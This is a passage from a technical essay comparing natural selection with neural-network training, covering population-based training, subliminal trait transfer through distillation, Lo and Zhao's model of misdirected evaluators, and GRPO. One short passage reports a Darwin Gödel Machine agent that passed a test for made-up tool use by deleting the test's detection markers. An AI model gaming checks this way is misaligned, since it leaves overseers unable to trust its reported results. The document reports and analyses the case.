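In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), Midler and Pan Vazquez applied the Baldwinian scheme to networks that learn by gradient descent. In each generation, their program briefly trains every network, scores it, and then makes children from the best networks by adding noise to the parameters those networks had before training. Midler and Pan Vazquez describe earlier work, including Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation, as Lamarckian on the grounds that it passed on learned connections, but Hinton and Nowlan state that their organisms passed on nothing they had learned.

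In one task, the networks had to link items with attributes, such as a canary with the ability to fly. The inherited parameters never became good at this task, and their error stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations, but the networks became much easier to train. A network from the last generation needed 148 passes through the data to reach the required accuracy, compared with 1,597 for a network without this evolutionary history.

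In the other task, a network had to keep a pole upright for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained by gradient descent and by an ordinary genetic algorithm kept it up for all 1,000. The network from the combined method lasted about 5 steps, no better than an untrained one, but it chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance would predict. Midler and Pan Vazquez take this as a sign of latent learning, though they measured the gain in learning speed only on the item task.

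Selection may not be the only cause of the faster learning. Each generation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. Over 4,000 generations without selection, the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.63, while the original parameters all lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks that start with very small parameters often learn slowly at first, so larger ones could speed up training even without selection. A run that chose parents at random would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't report one. The method also uses far more computation than it saves. Training 100 networks for 100 passes each over 4,000 generations takes 40 million passes, and the saving is about 1,450.

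### Population-based training, step by step

Population-based training is the best-known Lamarckian method. Engineers usually fix a network's training settings, which they call hyperparameters, or a schedule for them in advance. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let a population adjust them while it trains:

1. Each network trains by gradient descent with its own settings. In the experiments on games, this lasted for 1 to 10 million steps of play.
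2. The program compares the networks' recent scores.
3. If a network is in the bottom fifth, it discards its parameters and settings and takes those of a randomly chosen network in the top fifth.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, leaves the parameters alone, and resumes training.

In another version of the rules, the algorithm compares each network with a random rival and copies the rival over it only if the rival's lead passes a statistical test. In both versions, the parameters are inherited in the Lamarckian way, while the settings change only when a network is copied, by blind mutation.

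The comparison can use a different score from the one that gradient descent improves. When the researchers trained networks to translate English into German, gradient descent reduced the error on each word, while the program compared networks by BLEU, a measure of how closely whole translations match human ones.

A toy problem from the same study shows the benefit of passing on learned parameters. Two parameters both start at 0.9, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares, so it is highest when both are 0. One network's settings allow it to improve only the first parameter, and the other's only the second. Trained separately, each network ends with one parameter at 0 and the other still at 0.9, for a score of 0.39. The researchers then let the weaker network copy the stronger one's solution every four steps and slightly change the direction in which it trained. The pair reached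 the best possible score, mostly because copying preserved the progress made on one parameter when work on the other began.

In larger experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with the same number of networks training independently. The method raised the best agents' average score from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance on a set of three-dimensional tasks, from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 per cent on small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II. In translation, the gain over a carefully tuned schedule was smaller, from 22.30 to 22.65 BLEU points. Copying only the parameters or only the settings helped less than copying both. Using the final settings from the start of training also did worse than letting them change, so the method is useful because it finds a schedule rather than a single good value.

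Some of the gain comes from copying one agent's lucky discovery. If an agent happens to find a reward early, its copies can find it too, and this would happen even if every agent had the same settings.

### The bias towards short-term gains

Passing on learned parameters makes it hard to tell whether a setting is good. A network's score reflects all the training its ancestors received, under whatever settings they had. A newly changed setting has only until the next comparison to affect that score. If its benefit comes later, the program may already have overwritten the network.

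The step size illustrates the problem. Large steps keep the parameters bouncing around a good region, while small steps let them settle, so reducing the step size raises the score almost immediately. But small steps also slow the search for a better region. People who tune training by hand therefore usually keep the steps large for a long time before reducing them. Population-based training reduces them early, because networks with smaller steps score higher in the next comparison.

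Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, trained new networks on ImageNet, an image recognition test, using the best schedules that each method had found. Networks trained with schedules from population-based training reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned schedule.

Their remedy changes what counts as fitness. It divides the population into groups arranged in a chain. Networks in the last group still compete on current scores. In every other group, a network's fitness is how fast it would improve if it trained with the next group's settings. Separate workers, called evaluators, test this by copying the network's parameters and training them with those settings. If an evaluator does clearly better than the network it is compared with in the next group, that network copies the evaluator's parameters. A lineage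 can therefore train with large steps in one group and smaller steps in the next, instead of losing to rivals that reduced their steps too soon.

The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will finish higher. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of the resulting schedules to 76.5 per cent, recovering nearly all the lost accuracy but not beating the hand-tuned schedule. On two simulated robot tasks, it learned faster and finished higher than both the original method and random search. It also needs extra workers to act as evaluators, which made up 18 of the 50 workers in the largest experiment.

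Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, varied the time between comparisons instead. They divided 32 agents into four groups of eight and compared the agents within each group at a different interval: every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Agents in the slow groups have time to benefit from settings that take longer to improve performance, while agents in the fast groups improve quickly.

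The groups also exchange agents, and an agent can inherit parameters without settings. When an agent from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the loser copies the winner's parameters and settings. When the faster agent wins, the slower one copies only its parameters and takes its settings from the best agent in its own group. This lets the slower group use what the faster group has learned without inheriting a step size that may be too small for further progress. A version that always copied both parameters and settings did worse.

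The table gives rewards on three simulated robot tasks, averaged over seven runs with the highest and lowest results left out. In the column without copying, 32 agents train independently with randomly chosen settings.

| Task | Training steps | No copying | Population-based training | Four comparison intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 50 million | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 |
| Walker2D | 1 billion | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
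| Humanoid | 50 million | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 |
| Humanoid | 1 billion | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 50 million | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 1 billion | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |

On Walker2D, ordinary population-based training was ahead of independent training after 50 million steps, where experiments usually stop, but it barely improved over the next 950 million. It ended behind independent training on four of the study's five tasks.

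Small step sizes explain only part of the problem. Doulazmi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same fixed settings for every agent, so that the program copied only parameters. On some tasks, population-based training still did worse than agents that never copied each other, because the population lost variety. Each comparison replaces the worst eight of the 32 agents with copies of the best eight. If the best agent and its copies always ranked highest, they would number about 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 after successive comparisons. With a comparison every million steps, they would take over the population in about 6 million of the billion training steps. Rankings change during training, so real takeover is slower, but a population can still lose its variety long before training ends.

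Less frequent comparisons reduce both problems, but the best single interval differed between Humanoid (50 million steps) and HalfCheetah, another simulated robot (25 million). Using four intervals worked at least as well as the best single one, without the need to know the best one in advance. Doulazmi and colleagues did not compare their method with the 2021 remedy because the remedy has no public implementation, so it is unclear which works better.

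### Inheritance through a teacher's outputs

In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher, so the student can inherit from the teacher without receiving any of its parameters. One would expect the student to learn only what those outputs show, such as the teacher's way of solving equations.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can inherit a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then discarded any output that contained anything else. They trained a student, another copy of the original model, on these numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. The effect generally disappeared if teacher and student came from different base models.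 In a smaller test with networks that recognise handwritten digits, a student learned to classify digits from teacher outputs that had nothing to do with the digit classes, but only if both networks had started with the same parameters.

A tiny network shows why the shared start matters. Suppose one adjustable parameter, *a*, feeds two outputs, a liking for owls and the next number in a sequence, through fixed connections of strength 1. Teacher and student both start with *a* at 1. Training on owls raises the teacher's *a* to 1.5, which also raises its number output to 1.5. A student trained only to match that number output has to raise its own *a* to 1.5, so its liking for owls rises too. A student whose connection to the number output has a strength of −1 can match the teacher's 1.5 only by moving *a* to −1.5, which lowers its liking for owls.

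The same reasoning works for large networks if the changes are small. Let δ be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let *J* contain the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*δ. If the student reduces its squared error on the teacher's outputs, its first gradient step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The component of this step along δ is proportional to |*J*δ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same parameters, because otherwise *J* and δ describe different networks. It also covers only small changes, so it does not show how much of a trait will survive a long training run.

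In distillation, a trait can pass from teacher to student without anyone selecting it or noticing it in the training data. Removing mentions of owls from the data would not prevent this, because the data contains no such mentions.

### How fast the schemes adapt

Lo and Zhao compare the speed of Darwinian and Lamarckian inheritance in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. The environment then favours the same action for everyone, *a* with probability *p* or *b* with probability 1 − *p*. Individuals who chose the favoured action leave *m* offspring and the rest leave none.

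The best strategy for a lineage is to set *f* equal to *p*. If *p* is 0.8, a lineage that always chose *a* would grow fastest in most generations and die out the first time the environment favoured *b*. The loss from any other value of *f*, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is

*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This is the difference in average logarithmic growth per generation. It is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment's odds and the lineage's behaviour.

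Suppose the best value of *f* moves permanently from 0.2 to 0.8. One lineage has adapted to 0.8, while the rest of the population still has 0.2. The ratio of adapted to unadapted individuals quadruples whenever the environment favours *a* and falls to a quarter whenever it favours *b*. On average, the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83, per generation, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratio by 2.3 each generation. This average rise equals the unadapted lineage's growth regret.

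In the Darwinian version, behaviour never changes, so the population improves only as the adapted lineage takes over. Lo and Zhao prove that the time this takes grows with the logarithm of how rare the adapted lineage is at the start. In the Lamarckian version, each generation of the unadapted lineage also closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the optimum, and its offspring start from there. This fraction combines learning with transmission. If individuals close 60 per cent of the gap but pass on only half of that improvement, λ is 0.3, and the lineage's behaviour goes from 0.2 to 0.38, 0.51, 0.59 and so on.

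The table shows how many generations the population needs to reduce its growth regret to 1 per cent of the initial value:

| Adapted individuals at the start | Selection only, on average | With inherited learning, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million | 25 | 7 |
| None | Never | 7 |

Learning works even if no individual is adapted at the start, because the lineage can reach the new optimum itself. The Darwinian version has no mutation, so the population stays at 0.2.

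The long run looks different. Once the adapted lineage is common, selection reduces the unadapted lineage's share to about 43.5 per cent of its previous value per generation, since 1/2.3 is 0.435. Learning leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the behavioural gap. Learning is therefore faster in the long run only if λ is above 0.565. In general, Lo and Zhao's condition is

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the initial growth regret of the unadapted lineage. For a smaller move, from 0.4 to 0.6, closing just 8 per cent of the gap per generation is enough, because selection acts more weakly on a smaller difference.

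So slow learning can eventually make a population adapt more slowly than it would without learning. As the learners improve, the adapted lineage loses its advantage over them and stops spreading. The learners therefore stay in the population, and the remaining error shrinks only as fast as they learn.

The model has no Baldwinian version, but one can be added by letting unadapted individuals learn their way from 0.2 to 0.5 before they choose an action, while their offspring start again at 0.2. The population immediately grows faster, but the adapted lineage's advantage falls from 0.83 to 0.19, so that lineage takes more than four times as long to spread. Learning weakens selection here because it flattens an existing slope in the fitness landscape. It had the opposite effect in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where it gave a flat landscape a slope.

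Lo and Zhao's third version, agent-directed evolution, adds a search. Before learning, the agent generates *n* variants, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap between 0 and ρ, and an evaluator keeps the best. The long-run rates at which growth regret shrinks are

| Scheme | Rate per generation |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ |
| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2*G* |

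where *G* is the average value of −ln(1 − *x*) and *x* is the fraction of the gap that the best variant closes. If ρ is 1, *G* equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which keeps growing, though ever more slowly. If ρ is 0.5, *G* can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, because even a perfect variant leaves half the gap. When variants cost something, the best number is finite, and it is smaller if variants achieve less or if learning already works well.

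In a simulated move from 0.4 to 0.6, with one adapted individual in 10,000, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, regret took about 145 generations to fall to 1 per cent under the Darwinian scheme and 22 under the Lamarckian one. With agent-directed search, it took 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten. The drop from 22 to 6.2 comes from the assumption that every variant moves towards the optimum, which amounts to a second round of learning. It can't come from choosing among variants, because a single variant has no competitors. Choosing the best of ten accounts only for the drop from 6.2 to 3.9.

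The ranking of the three schemes therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, learning always goes in the right direction and takes nothing away from reproduction, while the Darwinian population gets no new variants. The theorems show how speed depends on these assumptions, but not whether real learning is accurate enough, or takes little enough away from reproduction, to satisfy them.

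In their last theorem, Lo and Zhao drop the first assumption and let learning and search aim at a wrong target. Suppose the true optimum is 0.8 but the evaluator's target is 0.6. Measured against 0.6, the agent improves as fast as it would with a correct target, so its scores don't reveal the error. Its true growth regret falls from 0.83 to 0.09 and stays there, so it leaves about 9 per cent fewer descendants per generation than the adapted lineage. Extra variants only bring the agent to 0.6 sooner.

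Lo and Zhao give a real example of a faulty evaluation. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

In the model, the adapted lineage eventually replaces the misdirected one, because reproduction depends on the true environment and not on the evaluator. The smaller the error, the longer this takes. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the adapted lineage needs about 11 generations to reach half the population if its rivals stay at 0.2, roughly 100 if they settle at 0.6, and about 1,300 if they settle at 0.75. The correction requires that some adapted individuals exist and that reproduction depend on something other than the evaluator. In population-based training, the evaluator's score determines which networks are copied, so a lineage that did better by the true standard would have no advantage.

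## Is gradient training of one policy a form of selection?

Genetic algorithms and population-based training copy networks, while ordinary gradient training adjusts the parameters of a single network without copying it. Yet several mathematical results show that, under certain conditions, selection moves a population's average along the same path as gradient training. Whether this makes gradient training a form of selection depends on those conditions and on what counts as the population. The population could be a set of imaginary networks, or the set of actions that one real network might take.

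### Random mutations that follow the slope

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a training rule that uses only one network and its latest mutant. The program adds a small Gaussian random number to every parameter and scores the result. It keeps the mutant if the error has not risen and otherwise restores the old parameters, much as in Rechenberg's method of 1965.

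The earlier toy network has one parameter, which is at 1 with a target of 3. Half of all small mutations raise the parameter. If mutations have a standard deviation of 0.1, the program keeps the upward changes, which average 0.08, and rejects the downward ones. The parameter therefore rises by an average of 0.04 per attempt, although the program never computes a slope.

Whitelam and colleagues proved that when mutations are very small, the average movement points exactly down the gradient, however many parameters the network has. Under the strict rule, which rejects every mutant with a higher error, the length of that movement doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. They also analysed a softer rule that sometimes keeps such mutants, but less often the more the error increases. The average movement under this rule is proportional to the slope, as in plain gradient descent.

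A single run looks quite different from the average because it also includes random noise. Under the strict rule, after *T* attempts a network has moved *T*/√(2π) times the mutation size down the slope and wandered √(*nT*/2) times the mutation size sideways, where *n* is the number of parameters. These distances are equal when *T* = π*n*, so a network with a million parameters would need about 3.1 million attempts to move as far down the slope as it had wandered sideways, even if the slope stayed the same throughout.

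The average change points in the same direction whatever the details of the selection rule. Suppose a parent splits into two mutated offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to survive. Only the part of each mutation that lies along the slope affects which one survives, so on average the sideways parts cancel and the survivor lies uphill of its parent. This assumes that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and that the fitness function is fixed.

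Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, reached a related result from a model of adaptation in population genetics. Their search tries many random changes of limited size and keeps the best. On a smooth slope, the best possible small change is the gradient step, so the search approaches that step as it makes more attempts. However, it needs far too many attempts to be practical. By their formula, about one random direction in 3,500 falls within 30 degrees of the gradient with ten parameters, and about one in 10³¹ with a hundred.

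They argue that real networks don't need such precision, because gradient steps vary. Ordinary training computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and in their test the steps from different batches of four were typically about 80 degrees apart. A random change may only have to resemble one of these many acceptable steps. With 20 attempts per step, their search trained a network of 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with over 60 per cent accuracy after 800 steps. Guessing would give 10 per cent, but gradient training does far better than 60 per cent on this easy task.

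Kucharavy and colleagues also found that successful mutations were as close to right angles as random pairs are, but this doesn't support their conclusion that combining several is pointless. In 9,854 dimensions, two improving changes share so little of the gradient direction that the angle between them differs from a random one by far less than the normal scatter. The shared part still adds up when a program averages many changes. With a hundred parameters and exact scores, a score-weighted average of about 300 small random changes lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. Getting that close by keeping only the best change would take about 10³¹ random changes.

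### From the Price equation to gradient ascent

Grimmer starts from a large population instead of a program. His derivation has five steps:

1. Selection multiplies each genotype's share of the population by its fitness. Each offspring's genotype then receives a Gaussian mutation.
2. Mutations are as likely to go one way as the other, so they don't shift the mean. The Price equation therefore leaves only the selection term, the covariance between genotype and relative fitness.
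3. That covariance equals *V* times *f*, where *V* holds the variances and covariances of the genotypes and *f* is the slope of relative fitness on genotype.
4. If the genotypes follow a bell curve, *f* is the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness. This gives Lande's equation, Δ*z̄* = *G* ∇ ln *W̄*, which the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s. Here *z̄* is the mean trait, *G* the genetic variance and *W̄* the mean fitness.
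5. If the population is narrow, its mean fitness is nearly the fitness of its average member. The mean genotype φ then moves by *V* ∇ log *F*(φ), where *F* is fitness.

The last expression is preconditioned gradient ascent, which means climbing a slope with a different step size in each direction. Variance acts as the step size, so a population that varies a lot in one gene and little in another changes faster in the first. Log fitness corresponds to the negative of the error.

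The toy network shows how good the approximation is. If log fitness is minus the squared distance from 3, its slope at 1 is 4. The table compares a gradient step with the effect of selection on a bell-shaped population centred on 1.

| Step size, or population variance | Gradient step goes to | Selection moves the mean to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 3.40 | 2.09 |

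Gradient training and selection agree when steps are small. When steps are large, the gradient step overshoots the target. The population's mean can't overshoot here, however wide the population is, because selection only changes how common the existing genotypes are, while a gradient step can land anywhere.

Frank (2025) claims more broadly, in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, that every update can be written as a force towards better performance, multiplied by a metric that rescales it, plus a bias and random noise. In evolution, the metric is the population's covariance. In Newton's method, an optimisation technique, the metric is the inverse of the curvature, so steps are longer where the slope changes slowly. Ordinary gradient descent rescales the force equally in every direction.

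Frank applies his law to single networks by shrinking the population until all its members are nearly alike. The covariance and the selection term then go to zero, so the metric has to come from something else. In a training run, it is a step size chosen by an engineer. Frank acknowledges this substitution and describes his law at that stage as "simply a notational partition of change". The step size plays the same role in the equation as a population's variance, but that doesn't make it a variance.

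### Which premises ordinary training meets

Grimmer objects that we can use Frank's law to classify an algorithm's parts, but we can't use it to determine whether any evolving population would behave like the algorithm. His own framework, which has stricter premises, is meant for determining this.

Fitness must not depend on which rivals are present, because in the proof parts of the population evolve separately and are then added back together. This condition holds for a network that learns to recognise digits from a fixed set of images, but not for a policy that learns by playing against copies of itself.

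Grimmer's full equivalence requires asexual reproduction because it relies on groups that never exchange genes. Gradient training involves no mating, so it does not violate this premise, but the premise limits the comparison to asexual species. Lande's equation also applies to sexual species, with a narrower definition of the variance.

Mutations must be blind and equally large in every direction. We can assume this because the population is imaginary. But mutation widens the population in every generation, and the approximation holds only while the population stays narrow.

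The distribution must be narrow enough that its variance multiplied by the curvature is much less than 1. In the toy network the curvature is 2, so a variance of 0.1 gives 0.2, and the approximation exaggerates the movement by a fifth. Kucharavy and colleagues point to evidence that large steps are critical for networks to generalise to new data. Engineers therefore have good reason to train with steps large enough to make the comparison poor.

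To keep the population narrow, Grimmer follows only part of it. Each generation, he divides the descendants into narrower groups and picks one at random. The chosen group's centre differs from the centre of the whole, so the mean takes a random jump, which plays the part of genetic drift. The variance of the jump is, to a good approximation,

*W* = μ² − (*V*′ − *V*)

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds, and *V* and *V*′ are the variances of the tracked group before and after the generation.

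Suppose the toy population has a variance of 0.01, and mutation adds 0.0025 per generation. Keeping the variance at 0.01 then requires jumps with a standard deviation of 0.05, slightly more than the 0.04 by which selection moves the mean. If the step size falls to 0.008, the standard deviation of the jumps rises to 0.067, because an even narrower group can occupy more positions.

Ordinary training lacks this noise because no one draws groups from a population. The random choice of examples does make gradient steps noisy, but Grimmer's framework treats this as an environment that changes between generations, not as drift. The required noise is zero throughout only if the step size rises by the same amount at every update, or stays constant in a population without mutation. Engineers usually raise the step size at the start of training and lower it later, and no single mutation rate removes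 the noise in both phases. Even a constant step size is only approximately allowed because selection reduces variance, which would halve in 50 generations in the toy population without mutation.

Adam, a widely used training method, needs more than added noise to count as selection. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and goes on moving in that direction even when the current slope is zero, whereas a population with no fitness differences can move only by drift. Adam also scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, including the current one. This conflicts with Grimmer's scheme, in which the group's shape must be set before chance decides where its centre lies, so the shape can't depend on the slope there.

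His repair calculates the scaling from earlier gradients only and turns momentum into extra variance along the direction of recent progress. Momentum then strengthens the response to a current slope in that direction but can't cause movement when there is no slope. Both the original Adam and the altered version climbed to the top of a narrow curved ridge, a standard two-parameter test. Plain gradient ascent with compliant noise wandered at random because the ridge's steep sides required a step size of three millionths. A two-parameter test is too small to show whether the altered method would train a large network well.

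If an engineer did add the right noise, Grimmer would call the run a valid simulation of one Darwinian lineage, and one could recover the total population by combining many such runs, each weighted by its accumulated fitness. But a simulation of a lineage need not include the competition that the lineage went through. At one extreme of Grimmer's framework, the tracked group has no variance, so the parameters follow a random walk unaffected by the score. He accepts this as a faithful simulation too, because selection is applied when the runs are weighted and combined. Meeting the noise condition therefore can't show that selection happened inside a given run.

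### Actions as the population

The actions a policy chooses among, each with some probability, form a real population. The earlier example treated each of the eight answers to one question as a variant whose share of the probability could grow or shrink.

Let *p* be an action's probability and *w* its relative fitness. After one round of selection, its new share is *pw*, so the change is *p*(*w* − 1). If relative fitness exceeds 1 in proportion to how far the action's reward *r* exceeds the policy's average reward *r̄*, then for very small steps

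rate of change of *p* = *p*(*r* − *r̄*)

This is the replicator equation, a standard model of selection without mutation. Dividing both sides by *p* shows that the logarithm of an action's probability rises at the rate *r* − *r̄*. The probabilities of a rare action and a common one with the same reward therefore change by the same percentage.

Most policies compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The ordinary policy gradient changes each score at a rate equal to that score's effect on the average reward. For a softmax policy with one adjustable score per action, this rate is *p*(*r* − *r̄*). The same expression appears in the replicator equation, but there it is the rate of change of the action's probability, not its score.

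The difference is large for rare actions. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, one with a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and the other with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.01, so under the replicator equation the log-probability of the rewarded action rises at a rate of 0.99. Under the policy gradient, that action's score rises at 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, and the other action's score falls at the same rate. The log-probability of the rewarded action then rises at only 0.0196, about 50 times more slowly.

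A larger step size can't remove the discrepancy, because the ratio changes during training. By the time the good action has a probability of one half, the replicator equation is only twice as fast. The table shows how long the good action takes to reach that point, in the units of time that the two equations share:

| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
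| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 5,009 |

If a better action starts out a hundred times rarer, selection takes only a fixed amount of time longer to make it common, because every copy multiplies. The policy gradient takes almost a hundred times as long, because a small change in a rare action's score barely changes the average reward.

One form of gradient training, the natural gradient, does reproduce the replicator equation exactly. Frank discusses it as a hybrid of local and population methods. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not the scores. For this simple policy, that removes the factor *p*, so each score changes at the rate *r* − *r̄*. The match with selection therefore depends on how the trainer measures the size of a step, not on whether the actions reproduce.

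In a real network the actions' scores depend on shared parameters, which weakens the comparison with natural selection. Suppose a model gives three answers equal probability: A is right, and B and C are wrong. A and B share a line of reasoning, represented by one parameter that is multiplied by 2 and added to both their scores, and each answer's score also includes a parameter of its own. Rewarding A raises the shared parameter, so at first B's probability rises too, by about 4 per cent per unit of time, while C's falls by 41 per cent. Under the replicator equation B and C would fall equally fast, since neither is rewarded. In this respect A and B resemble linked genes more than independent organisms.

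### Competition within a group of answers

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that the earlier comparisons set against evolution strategies, looks more like selection than the plain policy gradient does. Its name stands for group relative policy optimisation, and Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The formula that *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026) gives is typical. The model answers one question *G* times, and each answer gets a reward. The program then computes each answer's advantage:

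advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. A cap limits how much each update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Older methods compare each answer with a prediction from a second network. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), that network is often as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory.

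*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a completion's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to other completions from the same prompt. Relative fitness works the same way. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. Likewise, under Lewontin's conditions, a population without differences in fitness can't evolve by selection. As a practical remedy for training, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes saving up answers with non-zero advantages until there are enough for an update.

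Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for the slow start of rare successes. In the two-action example, with very large groups, the good action's log-probability would rise ten times faster than under the plain policy gradient, but still five times more slowly than under the replicator equation. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups contain no right answer, and the log-probability rises about 19 times more slowly than under the replicator equation.

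The resemblance breaks down further when several answers are equally good. Selection has no reason to prefer one of them, so in a large population their ratio stays constant. The policy gradient multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability, so the more common of two right answers gains on the other. Suppose a model starts with a 20 per cent chance of right answer A, a 2 per cent chance of an equally right answer B, and a 78 per cent chance of a wrong one. Following the two equations until the model is right 99 per cent of the time gives:

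| | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| Replicator equation | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Softmax policy gradient | 98.4% | 0.6% | 1% |

B ends up rarer than it started, although it earned the full reward every time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't prevent this in this model. With large groups, it multiplies all the changes by the same number, so the probabilities follow the same path at a different speed. Finite populations also lose equally fit variants through drift, but the loss in the table involves no chance.

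The full title of *Rewarding the Unlikely* refers to the concern that GRPO only sharpens a model's distribution, making answers it already favours more probable. Ba and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues each compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, and their results fit this concern. Reinforcement learning sometimes left a model solving fewer problems than before training when the model could make many attempts at each one.

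These tests measure how many problems a model can solve in several attempts, not the variety of its answers. They would miss the loss of B, because the model still solves the problem with A. A drop in the number of solvable problems therefore needs another explanation. Groups on a hard problem may contain a right answer so rarely that training on them does little to preserve the ability to solve it, while updates on easier problems keep changing the parameters that ability depends on. The toy calculation makes a loss of variety among right answers plausible, but testing for it would require counting different solutions to the same problem.

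### Where the mechanisms differ

The simplest argument against calling gradient training a form of selection is that it involves only one individual. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, notes that the Modern Synthesis, the dominant evolutionary theory of the twentieth century, treats evolution as a property of populations, not organisms. A definition alone doesn't settle much, but this one reflects a real difference between gradient training and natural selection. A single network has no rival that could replace it, and it gets its next update whether it scores well or badly.

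Rewarded answers don't reproduce either. The model generates an answer, the program uses it to adjust the parameters, and the next answer comes from the adjusted parameters. An identical answer may appear later, but it isn't copied from the first one the way an offspring's gene is copied from its parent's. Deleting every answer after the update wouldn't change the model's later answers.

Gradient training also assigns credit to each parameter separately, whereas selection gives an individual one result that all its genes share. Suppose a toy network has two parameters, both at 1 and each with a target of 3. A mutant that raises the first by 0.4 and lowers the second by 0.1 reduces the total squared error from 8 to about 7, so an accept-or-reject rule keeps both changes, including the harmful decrease. A gradient step raises both parameters by 0.4 and reduces the error to 5.1.

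Selection can separate good changes from bad ones only by comparing many individuals. For a network with a million parameters, getting within 30 degrees of the gradient would take a weighted average of about three million exactly scored mutants. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, works backwards through the network and finds the slope for every parameter with about as much computation as a few evaluations. It can do this because it uses the network's internal calculations, whereas selection uses only the result.

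Failed attempts also matter more in gradient training than in most genetic algorithms, where a policy that leaves no copies affects the next generation only by making room for others. In GRPO, if seven of eight answers are right, the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65 and each right one only 0.38, so the wrong answer has more weight in the update than any single right one. Modern evolution strategies also learn from low scorers, so this difference doesn't separate gradient training from every evolutionary method.

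When the error has a formula, gradient descent doesn't need to try out values. The toy network's parameter moves from 1 to 1.4 without 1.4, 0.6 or any other value being tried first. Gradient descent calculates this step without producing or testing alternatives, though the step could be described as the best of all possible small steps. It also adopts the result without checking whether the error has fallen. With a step size of 1.1, the parameter would jump from 1 to 5.4 and the error would rise from 4 to 5.8, a change that an accept-or-reject rule would have discarded.

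These objections don't undermine the mathematical results, which concern the average direction of movement in the limit of small steps. Whitelam and colleagues write that more complicated schemes, such as those that also mutate a network's structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. They compare their result to the proofs that a large enough network can represent any smooth function, which don't show how to solve a particular problem. Their accept-or-reject rule involves rivals, since each mutant either replaces its parent and has mutants of its own or disappears. Gradient descent has the same average movement without any rivals, so the average movement alone is not enough to tell which process produced it.

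Outside that limit, gradient ascent and an evolving population can produce very different results, as Grimmer's example of a maze shows. Every genotype in the corridors has the same fitness, those in the walls die, and a single exit leads to higher fitness. Gradient ascent without noise never leaves its starting point in a corridor, because the gradient there is zero. A large population spreads along the corridors by mutation, loses the individuals that hit the walls, and eventually reaches the exit.

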